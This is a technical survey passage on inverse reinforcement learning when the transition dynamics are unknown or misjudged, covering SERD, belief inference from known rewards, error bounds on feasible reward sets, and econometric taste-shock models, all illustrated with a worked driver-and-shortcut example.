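They criticize the two-stage approach because experts mostly visit the states they prefer. Demonstrations therefore contain few transitions from the states and actions experts avoid, and a dynamics model estimated from them is least accurate there. Model-free methods make up for the missing data by collecting more samples, which a learner with only logged demonstrations cannot do.

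### A likelihood for choices and outcomes

SERD has three sets of unknowns: the reward weights θ_R, the parameters θ_A of the dynamics the expert believes in, and the parameters θ_T of the real dynamics. Apart from a constant for the starting states, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L = Σ [log π(a|s; θ_R, θ_A) + log P(s'|s,a; θ_T)]

where the sum runs over all recorded steps. The policy term measures how well the reward and the beliefs explain the expert's choices, and the transition term how well the real dynamics explain what happened next.

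Written this way, the two terms share no parameters. At the junction, the accidents determine only the estimate of the real risk, and the choices determine only the estimate of the penalty times the believed risk. The terms are linked only if the learner assumes that the expert's beliefs are correct, so that θ_A = θ_T. A single transition model then has to fit both the choices and the outcomes.

Even so, joint estimation gains nothing at a single junction with an unknown penalty. The learner sets q to the observed accident rate and picks whatever d fits the choices, just as a two-stage learner would. The gain comes from sharing parameters between places. Suppose the driver passes an ordinary shortcut with a risk of 0.1 and a gravel one with a risk of 0.2, and the learner already knows from the ordinary one that the penalty for a ditch is 20. In 30 trips past the gravel junction, the driver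 takes the shortcut 8 times without an accident, and 8 such trips have a 17 percent chance of being accident-free. Counting accidents gives a risk of zero, but the joint likelihood is highest at 0.196, because a driver who thought the gravel was safe would have used it far more often.

Choices can give information even about a road the driver never takes. If the driver passes a third shortcut 20 times and always refuses it, the log contains no transitions from it. With d = 20, the chance of 20 refusals would be about four in a trillion if the risk were 0.1, and 38 percent if it were 0.3. The refusals therefore give the learner a rough lower limit on the risk, but no upper limit.

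### The gradient algorithm

Herman and colleagues maximise the likelihood by gradient ascent. The transition term is easy to differentiate. For the policy term, they use the softmax policy from maximum causal entropy, for which the derivative of log π(a|s) is the derivative of Q(s,a) minus its average over the actions available in s. What remains is to find how each Q-value responds to a small change in a parameter θ:

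∂Q(s,a) = ∂r(s,a) + γ Σ ∂P(s'|s,a) V(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Σ π(a'|s') ∂Q(s',a')

Here ∂ is the derivative with respect to θ, and P is the believed transition model. A parameter can change the action's immediate reward, the probability of each next state, or the value of the next states, and the three parts of the formula cover these effects in order. For the shortcut, raising q by 0.01 lowers the Q-value by 0.2, and so does raising d by 2.

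The algorithm works as follows:

1. Count the recorded transitions to get a starting estimate of the dynamics, and pick starting reward weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the current parameters, and derive the policy.
3. Apply the formula for ∂Q repeatedly until the derivatives settle.
4. Add up the derivatives over all recorded choices and transitions, adjust every parameter, and return to step 2.

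Herman and colleagues proved that step 3 always converges, because each round multiplies the error by at most γ. The method has to solve the whole planning problem for every update, as the original maximum-entropy methods do, and it has more parameters to update.

### The forest experiment

In Herman and colleagues' test, an agent navigated a satellite image that they had divided into cells of forest and open ground. The agent could try to move in one of four directions or stay put. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent slipped to one side. In the forest, a move succeeded with probability 0.3; otherwise the agent ended up in one of the remaining neighbouring cells or stayed where it was. The agent therefore had to choose between a short cut through the forest and a longer but more reliable path.

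The reward had only two weights, one for the brightness of the cell (which favoured roads) and one for the goal. The learner also had to estimate nine distributions over five outcomes, one for each direction on each terrain and one for staying put, for a total of 45 transition parameters. Cells with the same terrain shared these parameters, so a choice in one part of the forest was evidence about the dynamics throughout the forest.

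Herman and colleagues compared SERD with two learners that estimated the dynamics first and then kept that estimate fixed. One used causal-entropy inference, and the other used relative-entropy inference with sample paths simulated from the estimated model, because there was no real environment to sample from. SERD needed far fewer demonstrations to predict new ones well, and both its transition model and its policy were closer to the true ones. The advantage in prediction was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations. Relative-entropy inference did worst, probably because it shares the 2008 path formula's problem with random outcomes.

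In the transfer test, Herman and colleagues applied each learner's reward and transition model to a second satellite image. SERD again predicted the expert's behaviour best, and its advantage was significant with more than 12 demonstrations. Because they transferred the reward and the model together, an error in one could still offset an error in the other. They measured the transition model's accuracy directly but did not report how far the inferred reward weights were from the true ones.

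They also assumed throughout that the expert knew the true dynamics. This assumption let the learner estimate one transition model from both terms of the likelihood. Without it, the expert's choices would have carried no information about the real forest. They did not test the harder problem the paper poses, in which the expert's beliefs about the dynamics are wrong.

### Starting from known rewards

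Reddy and colleagues account for a person's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics by reversing the usual inference. Their learner observes the person on training tasks with known rewards and infers the dynamics the person believes in. It then uses those beliefs to interpret the person's behaviour on new tasks. The method needs the real dynamics only for comparison and for helping the person afterwards.

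Suppose the driver works for a delivery firm that charges 20 for every trip into the ditch. On delivery runs, the driver takes the shortcut 73.1 percent of the time. The log-odds are therefore 1, so 3 − 20p = 1 and the driver believes the risk p is 0.1. On private trips, the same driver takes the shortcut half the time. The log-odds are then 0, so 0.1 × d = 3 and the private penalty d is 30. If the real risk is 0.05, a learner that used it would infer a penalty of 60.

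In larger problems, the method fits a separate Q-function to each training task and one believed transition model to all of them. It minimises

−Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)²

where δ is the amount by which a Q-function violates the soft Bellman equation for the known reward and the believed dynamics, and ρ sets how heavily violations count. The learner never needs to see the outcome the person expected, only a set of beliefs that makes the choices sensible.

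A single training task is not enough, because the learner can explain any behaviour by assuming that the person expects every action to lead to the best possible next state. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals and the same dynamics. They also tried a prior under which the person may be confused about which action does what, but expects only outcomes that some real action could produce.

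They tested both remedies on a simulated user in a 7 × 7 grid whose buttons did not do what the user thought. More training tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate. The prior helped when the user had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had inconsistent effects when the confusion differed from cell to cell. A causal-entropy learner could use the inferred beliefs to recover accurate rewards from the user's misguided demonstrations. A variant of SERD that inferred the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this approach, which is unsurprising because it lacked the step that used known rewards. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm can in principle run with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

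### The Lunar Lander study

Twelve people played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites, each of which served as a training task. Reddy and colleagues described the players' beliefs as a probability distribution over 100 random configurations of the game's physics. The speed of the game mattered much more than the other six parameters, and the players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

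The team then used the inferred beliefs to assist the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the program computed where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action whose real effect came closest. Each person played 45 rounds with this assistance and 45 without, in varying order. Assisted players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less (p < 0.0001 for both). They made 84 actions per minute instead of 18, while the craft's average speed fell by 30 percent. On a seven-point scale, players' agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

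This is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that it describes what the players believed. Someone who knows the physics perfectly but reacts too slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may understand the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler model to save effort. A comparison with assistance that only slowed the craft down would have helped separate these explanations. With the human players, the researchers inferred where each player wanted to go next. They tested recovering a reward from mistaken beliefs only in simulations.

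The reward is also known in professional sport. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, calculated the best serve directions and found that most elite players could win significantly more service games by changing where they serve. A server presumably wants to win the game, so Rawat and Rust treat the choices as evidence of what servers believe about each direction. Even with the reward known, identifying the beliefs requires some restrictions on their form.

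### One product, two unknowns

Without known rewards, a learner that infers beliefs and rewards together can determine only that the penalty d times the believed risk equals 2 for this driver. About d itself, it can conclude only that d is at least 2, because the believed risk is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

How the product splits matters to anyone who wants to help the driver. Suppose the real risk is 0.1:

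| Believed risk | Penalty | Use of the shortcut | Real average cost of the shortcut | Better road for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 73.1% | 10 | Safe road |
| 0.1 | 20 | 73.1% | 2 | Shortcut |
| 0.4 | 5 | 73.1% | 0.5 | Shortcut |

The driver in the top row badly wants to avoid the ditch but underestimates the chance of ending up in it, and would be grateful for a warning. The driver in the bottom row hardly minds the ditch, so should take the shortcut every time.

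This ambiguity is in addition to the one from potential-based shaping, which remains even when the dynamics are known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results on shaping to continuous states and actions.

Observing the driver in several environments helps less here than when the learner knows the risks. Each new kind of weather adds an equation, but it also adds an unknown, which is the risk the driver believes that weather carries. If the driver's log-odds are 1 in the dry and −1 in the rain, the believed risks satisfy q₁d = 2 and q₂d = 4. The learner can conclude that the driver thinks rain doubles the danger, but not how large either risk or the penalty is. One more number would determine all three. It could come from an environment where the driver is very unlikely to misjudge the risk, such as a road that visibly always ends in the ditch, where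 the believed risk is 1.

### Priors on the expert's beliefs

Another reply is to assume that the expert's beliefs are probably close to the truth. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) write that earlier Bayesian work had suggested handling unknown dynamics by adding a prior over them, but they avoid estimating the dynamics altogether. One of their two models estimates Q-values by least squares from the recorded transitions. Since these estimates are proportional to the reward weights, the learner can search for the most probable weights without a transition model. The other model skips the reward and puts a prior directly on the Q-function, which is enough for choosing actions but doesn't separate the expert's preferences from the dynamics.

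Both models did better than most of the methods they were compared with in three test domains, including blackjack, even though those methods were given the dynamics. The tests measured the value lost by the resulting policy, not the error in the reward. Both models also still rely on the assumption about beliefs. If 2 of 10 recorded trips on the shortcut end in the ditch, the least-squares estimate of the risk is 0.2, and a driver with log-odds of 1 appears to have a penalty of 10. Rawat and Rust note more generally that model-free methods implicitly assume the expert's beliefs are correct.

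Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do infer both the reward and the beliefs, and they make the strength of the assumption adjustable. Their learner maximises the average of

log π(a|s) + λ log P(s'|s,a)

over the demonstrations, where P is the believed transition model. The number λ expresses how accurate the learner expects the expert's beliefs to be. They explain that without the second term, training would raise the reward and also make the believed dynamics rosier, so that the expert's actions seemed to lead to better places. The learner could not then distinguish a truly high reward from false optimism.

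The effect of λ depends on whether the driver's choices conflict with the observed outcomes. If the penalty is unknown, every pair of believed risk and penalty whose product is 2 fits the choices equally well, so even a tiny λ pulls the estimated belief all the way to the observed accident rate. For a driver who believes the risk is 0.1 on a road where it is really 0.05, the learner would infer d = 40 instead of 20. The prior alone determines which pair is chosen, without evidence about this driver's beliefs. On the delivery runs, the penalty is known to be 20, so the choices also constrain the estimated belief. With unlimited data, the estimate is 0.095 for λ = 1 and 0.068 for λ = 10, while the driver's actual belief is 0.1.

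Wei and colleagues tested the effect of λ on a 5 × 5 grid with deterministic moves, where an expert walked from one corner to a goal in the opposite one. They wrote the reward as the logarithm of a target probability, which was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With 100 demonstrations, the learners assigned the following probabilities to the goal:

| Learner | Target probability at the goal (true value 1) |
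|---|---|
| Two-stage, with a fixed transition model | 0.36 |
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

This is one of the few experiments that show the inferred reward alongside errors in the dynamics. The two-stage learner and the one with λ = 0.001 also gave high rewards to cells far from the goal, and their models allowed many diagonal moves that are impossible in the grid. These false moves went in random directions with the fixed model, but tended to point towards the goal with the small λ, as expected from the argument about optimism. Even the best learner placed less than half of the target probability on the right cell.

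Wei and colleagues describe λ = 0.001 as roughly the SERD method. That fits SERD's general formulation, in which the real dynamics don't constrain the expert's beliefs about them. The version that Herman and colleagues tested used the same parameters for the believed and real dynamics and weighted the two terms equally, which corresponds to λ = 1.

A large λ forces the believed model to be accurate where there are data, but elsewhere training can produce the dynamics under which the learner's own policy would perform worst. This has the useful side effect of making the learner plan cautiously in unfamiliar territory. In nine tests with simulated robots, at least one of the team's two algorithms beat the existing methods in six and came very close in two more. However, these tests score policies, and the pessimism that improves the scores is unrelated to what the expert believes about places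 it never visited.

### Other kinds of mistaken belief

People can also misjudge a situation because they overlook part of it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer biases in what people pay attention to. A driver who never notices the ditch would behave much like one who thinks it harmless, so inattention is another possible explanation for the same choices.

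*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula for inferring an agent's goal and beliefs together, but the beliefs are about the current state, such as whether the shortcut is flooded today, not about how likely each outcome is. The formula also includes a model of how the agent's beliefs depend on the state, which ties them to something other than the agent's choices, much as λ ties beliefs to the recorded outcomes. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on how to tell whether people act suboptimally because they cannot optimise or because their beliefs are wrong.

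*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner whose own transition model is inaccurate. The learner infers a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories and cannot observe the state directly. An error in its transition model distorts its estimate of the agent's state, which changes the features it attributes to each trajectory and hence the reward weights it infers.

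## Bounds on the error from estimated dynamics

In the shortcut example, the error in the inferred penalty has a simple formula because the penalty is the only unknown. In larger problems, many rewards explain the expert equally well, and the one a learner returns depends on how it breaks ties as well as on its transition model. To separate these two effects, *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) compares the feasible reward set under the true transition model with the feasible set under an estimated one, rather than comparing single rewards.

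### The distance between two sets of rewards

Suppose an optimal driver always takes the shortcut. At the true risk of 0.1, any penalty from 0 to 30 is consistent with this choice. A learner that assumes a risk of 0.05 would infer a range of 0 to 60, and one that assumes 0.2 would infer 0 to 15. The narrower range excludes the true penalty of 20, while the wider one includes it but also includes penalties above 30, which the driver's choice rules out at the true risk.

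The Hausdorff distance covers both kinds of error. It is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other set, which is 30 for the first learner and 15 for the second. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) compares the two kinds of error to failures of recall and precision. Recall requires that the estimated set miss no possible true reward, and precision requires that it contain nothing far from one.

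### The error-propagation theorem

Metelli and colleagues start from a formula that generates every feasible reward. Pick any number V(s) for each state. Then pick a non-negative shortfall ζ(s,a) for each action that the expert never takes, and set ζ to zero for the actions it does take. The expert is optimal under

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') − ζ(s,a)

and every feasible reward has this form. V is the expert's value function, and ζ is the amount by which an avoided action falls short of the best one. For the driver, V is −2 at the junction, −20 in the ditch and 0 at home, and ζ is 1 for the safe road. The formula gives −2 + 0.1 × 20 = 0 for the shortcut and −2 − 1 = −3 for the safe road, as it should.

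Now replace P with an estimate P̂ and keep V and ζ. The new reward explains the expert under the estimated model, and it differs from r only by the residual from the gravel example. An error in the estimated policy adds a second term. If the learner wrongly thinks that the expert sometimes takes an action, that action can't be worse than the others, so its ζ has to be zero. For every feasible r, the estimated set therefore contains a reward r̂ with

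|r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ e(s,a) ζ(s,a) + γ |Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)] V(s')|

where e(s,a) is 1 if the learner makes that mistake about the policy and 0 otherwise.

One query per state removes the policy term, because a deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state. The transition term shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of samples, and it multiplies each error in a probability by a state's value, which may be very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, state values can range from −100 to 100. Moving 0.01 of probability from a state with value 100 to one with value −100 then changes the reward by 1.98, almost the whole range of possible rewards.

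A similar bound holds in the other direction, from the estimated set to the true one. Like Zhan and colleagues' theorem, it guarantees only that some suitable reward is nearby, which need not be the expert's. Even a perfect bound on the distance between the sets would not resolve the original ambiguity about which reward is the expert's.

### How many samples the learner needs

Metelli and colleagues turned the theorem into a number of samples. Their learner has a generative model, which means that it can name any state and action and receive a random next state along with the expert's choice. If it samples all state-action pairs equally often, the number it needs is at most of the order of

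γ² R_max² S A / [(1 − γ)² (1 − γ')² ε²]

ignoring logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the acceptable error in the Q-values, and γ' is the discount factor of the environment where the learner will use the reward. Raising both discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 12,000. Halving ε multiplies it by four. For comparison, Villin and colleagues, whose learner starts with the exact dynamics of every environment, need only about twice as many demonstrations to halve their loss. Metelli and colleagues describe theirs as the first sample-complexity result for inverse reinforcement learning that they know of, though Komanduru and Honorio had published one in 2019.

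The guarantee covers transfer to a new environment only if every reward that is feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one. This is a strong assumption, and rain breaks it in the shortcut example. Penalties of 10 and 20 both fit the dry-weather record, but when rain raises the risk to 0.2, a driver with a penalty of 20 switches to the safe road, while one with a penalty of 10 stays on the shortcut. Metelli and colleagues consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting, because watching an optimal expert choose an action does not show how much worse the other actions are. They mention that observing the expert in several environments or assuming a softmax expert could remove the need for the assumption.

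Metelli and colleagues ran their experiments on very small problems. In one, an obstacle in the centre of a 3 × 3 grid turned the agent back 80 percent of the time. They then tested the copied policy and the inferred reward on grids where this happened 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent of the time. The copied policy did worse the more the grids differed, while the inferred reward led to an optimal policy. Villin and colleagues found the opposite when their learner saw only one environment, so the advantage of a reward over a copied policy seems to depend heavily on the problem. Metelli and colleagues also designed an algorithm, TRAVEL, that concentrates its samples where they matter most for the final policy. On a chain of six states, it reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that equal sampling needed.

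### Exploring without a generative model

Lindner and colleagues do not assume a generative model. Their learner always starts in the same state and can learn about another state only by travelling to it. It also has no known target environment, so it plans with its own estimated transition model, which makes the requirement stricter.

They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and no discounting. The theorem keeps its two parts:

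|r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ A(s,a) |π(a|s) − π̂(a|s)| + Σ V(s') |P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)|

Here π is the expert's policy, π̂ is the estimate, and A(s,a) corresponds to ζ. All these quantities may also depend on the time step. A and V cannot exceed the most reward the agent could still collect, so an error early in the task may matter more than one near the end.

The exploration algorithm, AceIRL, uses this bound to decide where to go:

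1. Estimate the transition model and the expert's policy from the data so far, and calculate how wrong the reward could still be for each state, action and time step.
2. Find the exploration policy that should most reduce this uncertainty, considering only errors that could affect a plausibly optimal policy.
3. Follow it for a fixed number of episodes, recording the transitions and the expert's choices.
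4. Repeat until the remaining uncertainty is small enough to guarantee the desired accuracy.

A simpler, greedy version treats the uncertainty from step 1 as a reward and explores where it is largest. Both versions need at most on the order of H⁵R_max²SA/ε² samples, the same as equal sampling with a generative model. One factor of H, the length of the task, arises because the reward may change from step to step. With a constant reward, the bound grows as H⁴, in line with the earlier result.

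The experiments show a larger cost of having to travel than the matching bounds suggest. The table gives the number of samples each method needed to bring its loss below 0.4, on a scale where the best policy scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1:

| Environment | Equal sampling, any state | TRAVEL, any state | Random exploration | AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 10,780 |
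| Double Chain | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 76 | 161 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 35 | 45 | 48 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 27 | 22 | 21 |

In the two hardest environments, AceIRL needed roughly six to ten times as many samples as the methods that can start anywhere. It clearly beat random exploration in both, but its greedy version did worse than random exploration in Four Paths. A loss of 0.4 is a lenient threshold, although Lindner and colleagues report similar conclusions for others. They score the inferred reward and the estimated model together, as in the forest experiment, so errors in the two can offset each other. The experiments therefore do not separately measure the accuracy of the reward, which is the subject of the theorem.

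### Continuous states and long horizons

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) considers a state that can be any number between −1 and 1, such as a position along a road. The learner knows the expert's policy exactly and can sample transitions from any state, so all the error comes from estimating the dynamics.

A table of probabilities is impossible here, because there are infinitely many states. Dexter and colleagues instead write the transition model for each action as a sum of simple functions φ, such as sines and cosines:

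P(s'|s) = Σ φᵢ(s') Zᵢⱼ φⱼ(s)

The matrix Z contains the coefficients. It is infinite, but if the probabilities vary smoothly, the learner can keep the first k rows and columns and ignore the rest. To estimate these, it draws n states at random, takes the action once in each, and averages the products φᵢ(s')φⱼ(s), multiplied by 2. Suppose the part it ignores has size at most ε, and

n ≥ (8k²/ε²) log(2k²/δ)

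Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest row sum of absolute errors in Z is at most 2ε. With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sample size is about 660,000 transitions for each action.

A second matrix decides whether the expert's policy is optimal. If the expert always takes action 1, then for any other action a

F = Σ γᵗ Z₁ᵗ (Z₁ − Zₐ)

with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Combining F with the coefficients of a reward gives the expected advantage of action 1 over action a in each state, and the expert is strictly optimal if this is positive everywhere. The learner finds a suitable reward by linear programming. It requires the advantage to be at least 1 at a grid of test points, which leaves a margin for errors in F. The result is a feasible reward, which again need not be the expert's own.

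If the error in each Z is at most ε, and no Z or estimate of Z has size greater than Δ, then the error in F is at most

2ε / (1 − γΔ)²

provided that Δ is below 1/γ. The square comes from the repeated use of the same estimated matrix. The term for t steps ahead contains t + 1 factors, each with its own error, so its error can reach 2ε(t + 1)(γΔ)ᵗ. Adding these up over all t gives the bound. (A learner that collects only the number of samples above has an error of 2ε in Z, which doubles the result.)

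With Δ = 1, the bound multiplies the error in Z by 200 at γ = 0.9, where the agent looks about 10 steps ahead, and by 20,000 at γ = 0.99, where it looks about 100 steps ahead. A horizon ten times as long therefore makes the bound a hundred times larger. Since the error in Z shrinks only as 1/√n, the learner needs 10,000 times as many samples to keep the same guarantee, even if k stays the same.

This is a worst case, in which the errors at every step all go in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, and in the team's simulations the estimate of Z reached a given accuracy with fewer samples than the formula requires. The proof that the whole algorithm returns a correct reward is more restrictive, because it requires Δ < 1/(2γ). For an orthonormal basis that includes a constant function, Δ is at least 1 because the probabilities of all next states must sum to 1, so the proof covers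 only discount factors below 0.5. Dexter and colleagues' test problem had γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45, slightly outside even the range of the bound on F, but the algorithm's failure rate still fell with more samples at the rate the theorem predicts.

Long horizons also amplify errors when the transition model is right and demonstrations are scarce. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) bounds the loss from inferring a reward with a discount factor γ̂ smaller than the expert's. One term contains the factor 2/(1 − γ̂)², which falls from 20,000 to 200 when the learner uses 0.9 instead of 0.99. The other term bounds the loss from planning with too short a horizon. For this change it is 90 times the largest reward, while the best possible return is only 100 times that reward, so the bound shows the trade-off but is too loose to give usable numbers.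 Tests on four tasks supported the prediction that an intermediate horizon works best with little data.

Xu and colleagues assume the transition probabilities are known and judge the result by how well the learner's policy performs. There is less reason to shorten the horizon when the goal is to recover the reward itself, since Skalse and Abate proved that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

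### Conditions that practice rarely meets

The ability to sample freely from any state is the hardest condition to satisfy outside a simulator. To estimate the risk on every road, a learner would have to send cars down all of them, including those that drivers have good reason to avoid. AceIRL doesn't need to be able to start from any state, but it still has to act in the environment and query the expert in the states it visits.

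A bound proportional to the number of states, S, is also of little use for a road network with 200 million states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli write in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) that no existing algorithm for estimating the whole feasible set could handle large state spaces. They turned to linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities are linear in known features, so the learner doesn't have to estimate them separately for each state. Dexter and colleagues need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the state, unless the state splits into small parts that evolve independently.

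All of these analyses also assume an optimal expert, so ordinary human inconsistency can make their results wrong. The softmax driver takes the shortcut 73.1 percent of the time and the safe road otherwise. An optimal agent would use both roads only if they were equally good, so the feasible set contains only one penalty, 30. The true penalty is 20, and neither more data nor a perfect transition model would correct the error.

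### Imperfect experts

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) keeps one optimal expert and adds others whose losses have a known upper limit. Suppose a second driver always takes the safe road, and the learner knows that this loses at most 1 per trip compared with the best choice. Then 3 − 0.1d is at most 1, so d is at least 20, and the feasible set shrinks from 0–30 to 20–30. An extra expert helps most if it behaves differently from the optimal one but performs almost as well.

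The extra information can also make a wrong transition model more harmful. If the learner assumes a risk of 0.05, the first driver alone gives a range of 0 to 60, which includes the true value. Adding the second driver narrows the range to 40 to 60 and excludes the true value.

Poiani and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs in the worst case, given a generative model. For a fixed accuracy and discount factor, the bound grows with A times the square of S when there are many states, because the learner must estimate S probabilities for each state-action pair. Imperfect experts who take some actions only rarely can raise the bound further. Uniform sampling comes within logarithmic factors of this bound when the imperfect experts are close enough to optimal.

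In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared limit on how much it loses compared with acting optimally. The learner keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. The softmax driver loses 0.27 per trip on average. If that is the limit, the acceptable penalties range from 20 to 33.7, which puts the true penalty back in the set, at its edge. A learner that estimates the risk at half its true value gets a range of 40 to 67.4 instead.

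Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set if the transition model stays fixed. Kim and colleagues also prove that poor demonstrators can reveal which rewards make the optimal policy best, if together they cover enough of the task. In a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, they measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best behaviour under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for a maximum-entropy method.

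The declared limits are a weak point because researchers seldom know how much a demonstrator loses. Kim and colleagues suggest treating the limits as settings to tune.

### Learning from logged data

Kim and colleagues also give an offline version for a learner that has only recorded data. It replaces the average over possible next states with an average over the recorded ones, and checks its constraints only for recorded states and actions. They tested it by training a language model to solve arithmetic problems with software tools. The learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.3 percent for the maximum-entropy method. Text has deterministic dynamics, because the next state is the text so far plus whatever the model writes next. The moves in the grid experiment were also deterministic, so neither experiment shows what happens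 when the learner misjudges a transition probability.

Other offline methods build a transition model from the log and try to limit the effect of its errors where data are sparse. *CLARE* (2023) trains several neural networks, each predicting an average next state and a spread around it. It uses the largest predicted spread as a measure of model error to keep the learner's policy close to the recorded data. In random environments, a large spread doesn't necessarily mean that the model is poor, because an outcome like that of the shortcut remains uncertain even after a million trips.

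In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), the learner searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely, and models the expert as an agent that is penalized wherever the learner's transition model is uncertain. The method has statistical guarantees for the estimated reward. It outperformed earlier offline methods by a large margin on simulated robot tasks, including some from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data.

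Caution makes sense for a robot that has to act on an uncertain model, but it can distort the reward inferred from an expert. Suppose the learner correctly estimates the risk as 0.1, but from only a few trips, and subtracts 0.5 for this uncertainty. To match the driver's log-odds it solves 3 − 0.1d − 0.5 = 1 and infers a penalty of 15. The driver, who knows the road well, made no such deduction. With more data the deduction shrinks and the estimate approaches 20, but on rarely travelled roads the inferred reward will partly reflect the learner's ignorance.

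### Preferences between trajectories

People can also reveal a reward by comparing two recorded trajectories, a method developers use to fine-tune language models. This largely avoids the need for a transition model. Someone who is indifferent between a trip that ended in the ditch and a detour with a cost of 20 has revealed that d = 20, regardless of the risk q.

The dynamics matter again if the learner can't see which states occurred. Suppose the log contains only travel times. A trip into the ditch is always slow, and 10 percent of trips that avoid the ditch are slow because of traffic. With q = 0.1, a slow trip on the shortcut has a 52.6 percent chance of having ended in the ditch. A learner that assumes q = 0.05 puts the chance at 34.5 percent. If people rate slow trips according to the correct chance, this learner has to infer a penalty of 30.5 to explain their ratings.

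*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, from June 2026, bounds how far such errors can distort the reward weights. Errors in the estimate of the hidden state could build up, because the learner updates that estimate at every step with the same faulty model. The paper proves that the expected error in it after t steps is at most

c (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), with α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

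where c is proportional to the error in the model's parameters. The number κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from two different states, and κ_Φ is the same for observations. If κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, then α = 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2c, however long the trajectory. The randomness of the environment makes old mistakes irrelevant. If κ_P is only 0.5, α is 1.25 and the theorem does not apply. It never applies when actions have certain outcomes that depend on the current state, as on a road map.

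The bound on the error in the reward weights has three parts. The first is statistical and shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The second comes from the faulty model, and the third from a correction that keeps the calculation stable. Together, the last two are of the order of the square root of the error in the state estimates, so halving them requires state estimates that are four times as accurate. Collecting more comparisons does not directly reduce them.

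Unlike the theorems about feasible sets, this one bounds the distance to the true reward weights. This is possible because it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's answers follow a softmax rule with a known noise level. However, the constants are very large. The first two parts contain a factor that grows exponentially with trajectory length. For ten steps, with features and weights of size at most 1, this factor is about 485 million.

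## How econometrics handles the same problem

Economists' dynamic discrete choice models give the same choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy, but economists explain the randomness in people's choices differently, which changes what the inferred values mean. They also usually report standard errors for their estimates.

### Taste shocks instead of an entropy bonus

In a dynamic discrete choice model, the driver at the junction never makes a mistake. Each road has an extra payoff ε, called a taste shock, that changes from day to day and that only the driver sees. On some days, the driver needs to stop at a shop on the safe road. The driver takes the road with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution with mean 0 and scale 1, the choices follow the softmax rule, and the average payoff from the chosen road, including its shock,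 is −1.69, the soft value of the junction.

The shocks take the place of the entropy bonus. As Rawat and Rust explain, the shock to an action averages −log π(a|s) when the agent chooses it. For the driver, this is 0.31 on shortcut days and 1.31 on safe-road days. The second figure is higher because the driver takes the worse road only when the shocks favor it enough. Weighted by how often the driver takes each road, the average is 0.58, the same as the entropy bonus.

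Whether the driver would benefit if the council closed the safe road depends on which interpretation is right. If the trips on the safe road were errors, the shocks are not part of the driver's payoff, and the closure helps by raising the average reward from −2.27 to −2. If the driver had good reasons for those trips, the shocks are part of the payoff, and the closure lowers its average from −1.69 to −2. The driver's choices at the junction are not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

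### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models how Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. The main analysis uses up to ten years of records on 104 buses.

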